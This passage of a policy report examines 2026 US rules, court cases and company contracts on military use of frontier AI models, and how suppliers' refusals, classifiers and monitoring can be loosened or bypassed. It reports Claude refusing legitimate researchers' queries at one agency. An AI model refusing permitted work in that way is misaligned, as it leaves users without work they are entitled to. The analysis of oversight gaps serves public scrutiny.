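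- With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or group of targets. A guided missile that steers itself to a target an operator has chosen belongs here.
- With a supervised autonomous weapon, the weapon selects targets while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a fully autonomous weapon, no person intervenes after activation.

All of them must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and exercising judgment does not require manual control. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over an area for two hours, knowing how the drone behaves and what else is in the area, may have exercised enough judgment without seeing any individual target.

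The directive's procedures are more demanding than that phrase. Engineers must show that a weapon works under realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the weapon can't stay within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for more input. Autonomous weapons covered by the senior review need approval from three top officials before development and again from three before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Changes to how the system operates, including those from machine learning, require new tests. A weapon that relied on a frontier model might therefore need retesting with each new version, which would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's goal of fielding models within 30 days of release.

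For frontier models, the directive's exclusions matter most. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It does not cover Maven as long as the Pentagon regards it as decision support. It also does not cover a model that breaks into computer networks, even though cyber capability prompted the June executive order.

CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would close part of this gap, but officials would have to rewrite the definition and then change regulation, doctrine and training to match. Just Security's July article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms instead, because people already confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS better identifies where the risk lies, since the strike on the Minab school began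 with a database entry and a list of recommended targets. But its proposal could subject much ordinary planning software to weapons reviews unless the new definition were narrow.

The Pentagon has itself blurred the terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes it as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive requires human judgment, but its category of full autonomy covers weapons with no human in the loop. The Pentagon's revised targeting manual, which is not public, says fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

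Outside the directive, the Pentagon relies on softer guidance. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including testing and monitoring. The tenets also apply to software that is not a weapon. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. The director of the review confirmed that the memo is not binding.

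### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order on cyber capability, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. In mid-September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

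Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or weakened human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Officials may have missed the deadline because they are taking more care, or the work may just be behind schedule.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The memorandum calls for rapid access to frontier models from several suppliers.

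NSPM-11 does set some limits on government use. AI systems must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and commanders remain accountable. But the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court and contains no list of forbidden military uses. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced along with its associated guidance, came with such a list. Among other uses, it banned removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, so some limits may exist in documents the public cannot read.

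Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June executive order and the memorandum as a shift toward a more cautious, custodial approach. That reading fits the executive order well, but the memorandum is cautious mainly about suppliers who might interfere with the military's systems, and it directs the military itself to deploy AI faster. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns that the coming update to Directive 3000.09 could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

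### The annual defense authorization acts

Congress writes most of its military AI rules into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act's provisions on autonomous weapons have so far mainly required the Pentagon to disclose what it is doing. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

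The fiscal 2026 act adds a duty to report any waiver of the directive's review process. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Pentagon must send an unclassified notice within 30 days that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. Congress could therefore learn of a waiver after the weapon is in use. Another provision set up a committee of senior officials to prepare a policy on advanced AI, including measures to preserve human decision-making, with a report due by January 31, 2027.

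The same act also requires an assessment framework, which is more relevant to frontier models. The Pentagon must use it to assess its "major" systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues note that a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The number of users is a poor measure of risk in military decisions. GenAI.mil easily qualifies as major, but a targeting tool used by 40 specialists would not, however many strikes it influenced.

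The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would go much further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft, which a committee finished on June 10, would turn the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, enough data to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

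The draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. Its record-keeping rules may be more useful day to day. If they had applied to Maven in February, investigators might now know whether a language model contributed to the Minab recommendation. But the testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

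The House Armed Services Committee's own draft included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, an update to policy on autonomous systems, and a program for reporting AI incidents. None of this is law yet. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on a final text was still underway.

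Even the Senate's rules might not settle what counts as human judgment. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", since the person pressing it may lack the time or information to disagree. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed asking whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails where the military will use it, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. These questions would apply equally to a drone and to a language model that ranks targets.

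### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. For most of that time they could not agree on how to define them, but in September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed by consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The group's final report also set out possible elements of an international agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to use the report as the basis for a year of negotiations on a binding treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others.

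Support for negotiations was broad. On October 29, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Fakti's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, while China abstained. But the vote did not bind the treaty's members, who decide by consensus. When they met in Geneva in November, supporters proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027.

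The UN conference on autonomous weapons ran past four in the morning on November 21, and Russian objections to procedural rules had already forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that members agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028 but did not commit to making it legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this an important achievement after more than ten years of talks. One diplomat from a country that wants new law found it "disappointing" but thought it could have been much worse.

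The kind of treaty campaigners want would cover weapons like the drones in Zaporizhzhia. It would probably not cover a model that sorts intelligence for an officer, because a person still selects the target, at least formally. The existing law of war binds the officer who approves an attack, whatever software recommended it.

InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the current forum, because it needs the consent of all 128 members. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. Most of the world's countries joined those treaties, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither.

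## Where contracts and company policies draw the line

The law does not regulate most decision-support software, so the most specific limits on military use of frontier models have come from the companies that build them. Those limits began as public rules for all customers. By 2026, the limits that mattered were terms each company negotiated with the Pentagon, largely in private.

### From bans to "any lawful use"

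Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses. According to The Intercept, OpenAI deleted the ban that year, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people. Both rules were broad. Read literally, OpenAI's ban covered a chatbot that answers soldiers' payroll questions as well as one that ranks targets.

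Anthropic wrote a looser version of its usage policy for the platforms through which the Pentagon used Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

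Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that Anthropic's existing contract had no such clause and that wording this explicit is unusual in defense contracts.

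The clause ties the boundary to whatever the law permits at the time, so it allows any use that no law restricts. If an executive order forbids intelligence staff to compile a certain kind of file on Americans, they may not use the model to compile one. If the president amends the order to permit such files, they may use the model for this the next day, even though nobody has changed the contract or consulted the supplier. A new act of Congress restricting a use would tighten every such contract just as quickly. Until someone sues, Pentagon lawyers decide what the law permits, often for classified operations the supplier never hears about.

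### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

The dispute began in fall 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded draft wording by email from December 4 to March 4.

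Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed the model was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. A better model could remove this objection. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, stated that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

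On surveillance, Anthropic similarly argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. According to the District Court, it also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that lawmakers did not have such tools in mind when they wrote the current rules. A more reliable model would make this second problem worse. Anthropic added that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the dispute was not purely technical.

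Michael's best practical complaint was that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for permission to cross one of the lines. He said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon this at a meeting on December 4. The District Court described it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Still, an officer under missile attack does not have time to wait for a company's permission.

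### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

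Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

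Hegseth later signed formal designations under two separate laws, on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days before that email, he had written a memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable security threat.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9, because each law has its own route for appeals. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of the military's AI supply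 during a war.

Lin's final ruling on August 27 largely favored Anthropic. By then the government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery and sabotage it. The government still argued that it distrusted Anthropic, and Michael's four-page memo based this distrust partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the Pentagon may choose any vendor but may not punish a company for criticizing it.

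On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both courts considered the same facts but applied different laws.

| | 2010 procurement provision | 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District Court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
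| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation struck down, permanent injunction | Designation upheld and in force |

The D.C. Circuit majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might cost lives by refusing to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the supporting evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 act also requires malicious intent.

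The majority's reading of the law is reasonable, because "any person" is plainly broader than "adversary". Its view of the facts is weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals, and that the court relied on the fact that the company had trained Claude and could, in theory, send updates. But every developer trains its own models, and OpenAI's agreement even lets it run and update its own filters while the Pentagon is using the model, which gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had on classified networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government could now use the act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

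Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

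The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts under the 2018 act, but the injunction blocks Hegseth's much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The designation has not crippled the company, which went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

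Claude's removal from classified networks went ahead despite the lawsuits. Vincent reported that most of the work had moved to other models by September and that Michael expected to finish that month. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation.

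### What the four companies agreed to

The public has seen only parts of these contracts, so a comparison has to combine published wording, court findings and press reports.

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | Most military and intelligence uses allowed |
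| OpenAI | Model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | "All lawful purposes" |
| Google | Accepted "all lawful use"; classified contract unreleased as of September | Same | "All lawful use" |
| xAI | Accepted "all lawful uses"; classified contract unreleased as of September | Same | "All lawful uses" |

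Google and xAI accepted the clause first. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that both had also removed some restrictions from the models themselves. On February 23, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems on the same terms. Google reached a classified agreement after the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's public promises are stricter than its contract. The company announced three "red lines", saying its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract wording it published begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", and its limit on weapons applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits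 some that no person supervises, so the limit might not apply to those. OpenAI also relies on other protections, mainly a rule that its models run only in the cloud.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen it. The published text best supports that claim for the weapons directive, which it cites by date, January 25, 2023, but it names the surveillance laws and the main executive order on intelligence without specifying a version. Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. If the new version relaxes the rules, OpenAI could insist on the old ones, while the Pentagon could reply that "Department policy" means current policy.

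Anthropic sought bans that would apply even to uses the government considered legal. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* identifies this as the main difference between Anthropic's position and OpenAI's. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Both companies stood to gain from disparaging a competitor, but each had a point. Anthropic's wording was firmer, but on classified networks the company could neither see nor stop a violation.

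Anthropic has since tightened its general rules. From October 8, the rules bar customers from using Claude to arm drones or to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. In November, Michael complained that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". His complaint fits the October rules better than it fits the two uses in dispute in February.

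### Human responsibility, oversight and control

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI's agreement reflects a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". The contract itself mentions "oversight protocols" and "human control". These terms require quite different things, though they sound interchangeable.

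Suppose an officer signs an order for armed drones to guard a port until morning, then goes to bed. During the night, a drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and sinks it. The officer is responsible even if nobody was awake at the time, because they gave the order and a court-martial could hold them to account.

Oversight adds a person who watches the drones and can call them off. This might have saved the boat, depending on how many drones the person was watching and how many seconds they had to act. Control in the strictest sense would mean that no drone fires until a person has chosen the target.

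A promise of human responsibility rules out very little, because military commanders already answer for the weapons they use. A promise of human oversight can rule out more, but only if the contract specifies what the person sees, how long they have to decide and whether they can stop the attack. The withheld oversight section of OpenAI's agreement might contain such details.

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have prevented any use of Claude in the port, but not its use with a list of 300 proposed targets that an officer approves in an hour.

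### Ranking suspects from phone data

The easiest way to test the limits on surveillance is with a single request. Suppose a bomb goes off outside an American air base, and the base's intelligence staff buy six months of phone-location records for the nearby city from a data broker. The records cover 800,000 phones, each identified only by a code. An analyst asks the model to rank the 50 phones whose movements look most like scouting, then identify each phone's owner from its overnight location.

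The purchase may well be legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The case did not involve data that anyone can buy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy such data. Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance concerned this kind of data. No office could study how 800,000 people spend their evenings without software, but he warned, in a statement that TechYes reproduces, that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life.

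An "any lawful use" clause with no other limits would allow a request to find 50 people in a city if Pentagon lawyers approved it. Anthropic's terms would almost certainly forbid it, because the model would have to examine the whole city to find them.

The wording OpenAI published on February 28 ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which would not clearly rule out a search for a bomber that had a stated purpose and a supervisor's signature. On March 2 the company added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data. The new ban covers the request almost word for word. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

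The analyst could still say that the tracking was not "deliberate" because the search was for foreign agents and the Americans in the data were incidental. The new language also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which lets the Pentagon argue that the ban was never meant to cover lawful tracking. OpenAI's revised wording is still stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because the added ban does not depend on the word "mass". The table shows how each set of terms would probably apply to the request and two variations on it.

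| Request | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI after March 2 | "Any lawful use" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 800,000 phones in an American city | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the tracking counts as incidental | Allowed if lawyers approve |
| Track 12 named American suspects with bought data | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if lawyers approve |
| Rank phones in a foreign city, with an officer approving each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the strikes are lawful |

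The foreign case is the closest to what the military reportedly did with Claude in the Iran war, and none of the terms would prevent it. It is also where an error in the ranking is most likely to kill someone. The 2026 dispute was about uses at the edges of military AI, and both sides accepted the many uses in between.

### How eight suppliers weaken each other's terms

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The announcement, which Campfyre reposted, lists eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

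The Pentagon has a good reason to want several models. Michael said it was a mistake to have depended on any single model, because it might fall behind. But if one company's terms forbid a task, officials can now give it to another company's model. The military is then limited, in effect, by the loosest of the eight contracts, and a strict contract mainly affects which company gets the work.

If each of eight suppliers had a 90 percent chance of refusing a certain use, and each decided independently, the chance that all eight would refuse would be about 43 percent (0.9⁸). This figure is only an illustration, because real companies do not decide independently and some of the eight mainly sell computing power. Competition probably makes a unanimous refusal even less likely. Some OpenAI employees wanted to supply the military so that Grok would not gain an advantage, according to Albergotti,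 and in February Hegseth used the other vendors' compliance to pressure Anthropic.

Hegseth's January strategy also makes switching suppliers easier. It directs program managers to build AI systems from parts that another company can replace without the main contractor's help. A supplier keeps some bargaining power only if its model can do something the others cannot. Officials kept seeking access to Mythos, for example, after declaring its maker a security risk.

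### Who should set the limits

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. Nobody elected Anthropic's board, they say, and the next company to impose its values might have worse ones. It might refuse to help defend Taiwan to protect its sales in China. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, concedes that a "company may criticize the government and decline its business," but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether its product will work. Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over wartime decisions "that are ultimately state obligations". Amodei also accepts that the Pentagon makes military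 decisions. The argument gives the Pentagon a strong reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish the company it stops buying from.

The argument for letting suppliers restrict how their products are used starts with their knowledge of those products. A helicopter manufacturer sets a maximum load, and an army that ignores it endangers its own crew. By the same reasoning, a developer that has watched its model fail in testing should be able to refuse to sell it for a job where failure kills people. Seventeen former national security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, made a related argument to the D.C. Circuit in October, writing that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).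 The argument from product knowledge supports limits on autonomous weapons better than limits on surveillance, because Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails but has no special authority on how much the government should know about its citizens.

Congress could settle that question for every supplier at once. If a statute banned mass analysis of purchased location data, contracts allowing "any lawful use" would no longer permit it, and no company could win business by offering looser terms. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and in its July statement of principles it says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It is unclear which uses OpenAI considers highest-risk.

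Legislation suits surveillance best, because the disagreement there is about what the law should allow. Whether a model is reliable enough to use with weapons, by contrast, depends on the version, the task and the data, all of which can change several times while a bill is in committee. Congress could require proof of reliability before the military uses a model this way, but someone would still have to run the tests, and the developer would need to be free to report a bad result without losing its other government work.

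## What technical safeguards can and cannot enforce

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". OpenAI says it can also enforce its limits by technical means, because it runs its own filters, keeps its models in data centers and sends staff with security clearances. It claims this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines.

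Suppliers have five main tools for holding a line after they sign.

| Tool | What it can observe on a classified network | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The text and images in the current conversation | The developer until delivery, then whoever picks the version to run |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | OpenAI runs its own; Google must adjust its filters on request; Claude Gov's monitor only keeps scores, which Anthropic cannot read |
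| Cloud-only deployment | Nothing, since it only limits where the model runs | The Pentagon and the cloud company, under the contract |
| Cleared company staff | Whatever the Pentagon lets them see | The company employs them; the Pentagon grants access |
| Usage logs | Every recorded request and answer, and patterns over time | The Pentagon, unless a contract gives someone else access |

### Refusals built into the model

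Developers train models to refuse much as they train them to be helpful. During fine-tuning, they give the model requests it should decline and reward it for declining. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it goes with the model, even onto networks the developer cannot access. No other safeguard works as well without the customer's cooperation.

Refusals are also crude, because the model relies only on the conversation and cannot check who is asking. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. That response is sensible for the public, but a targeting office with a contract for lawful military work would get the same one. The Centers for Disease Control had this problem with the commercial version of Claude.

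The government also worries about undisclosed refusals. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a July 30 hearing at which the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, raised this concern. He said a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specifications, but nobody can do this with a model, and each new version might contain a guardrail that the developer has not disclosed. Judge Lin asked whether a shipment of drones might also hide unwanted software. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque.

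Testing only partly solves this. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 10,000. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of revealing any such refusal (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), while a headquarters that sends 5,000 requests a day would encounter one every two days on average. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer's models. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, also pointed out that the government raised it only after Anthropic had shown that it could not tamper with Claude in service.

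### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon tried to reduce unwanted refusals by asking OpenAI for mission models with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, in the copy the government released to The Intercept. OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

OpenAI says the released copy is a draft. According to OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans, the Pentagon proposed the phrase, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company.

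The Intercept had reasons to doubt this. It had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer in the records case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that someone had their "wires crossed" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

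OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and the signed text would disprove it if it were false. The government's account deserves less because it changed within hours. Bliss's statement would also be true if the phrase had been in force for a few weeks before a later amendment replaced it. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Both sides say the Pentagon asked for the wording.

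Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could, but a model with working safeguards can also have a low refusal rate. If one request in 1,000 is prohibited, a model that refuses exactly those requests has a refusal rate of 0.1 percent, while a model that refuses nothing has a rate of zero. Both would satisfy a contract that requires only a low rate. To distinguish them, the contract would need separate figures for how often the model refuses permitted work and how often it refuses prohibited work.

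### Who can loosen the filters

Albergotti reports that Google and xAI "even removed some model-level restrictions" when they accepted the "all lawful use" clause, but does not say which ones. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon responded to a request for comment. The phrase might mean that engineers retrained a model to refuse less, or only that they changed the filters around it, which is quicker and easier to reverse.

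According to Albergotti, OpenAI offered the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its usual refusals. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. It is therefore unclear whether or how OpenAI's military version differed from the public one at the time.

Google's later agreement for classified networks goes further. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google must adjust its safety settings when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, reads the terms as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. The agreement says that Google's technology "should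 not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. On these terms, Google's filters can still stop a soldier who misuses Gemini against orders, but they cannot stop the Pentagon from doing something it has decided is legal.

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safeguards. But *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations, who said OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considers legal. The contract language OpenAI has published does not specify whether a filter can block a use that a Pentagon lawyer considers legal.

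NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, makes OpenAI's position harder because it bars material changes that the government has not approved. If OpenAI updated a classifier to block a new kind of request, the Pentagon could call that a material change.

### The same request for a flood and for a strike

A classifier gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be prohibited. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the surrounding software can block the request, alert a person or only log it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. According to the District Court, a monitoring program on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot interfere with the model, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

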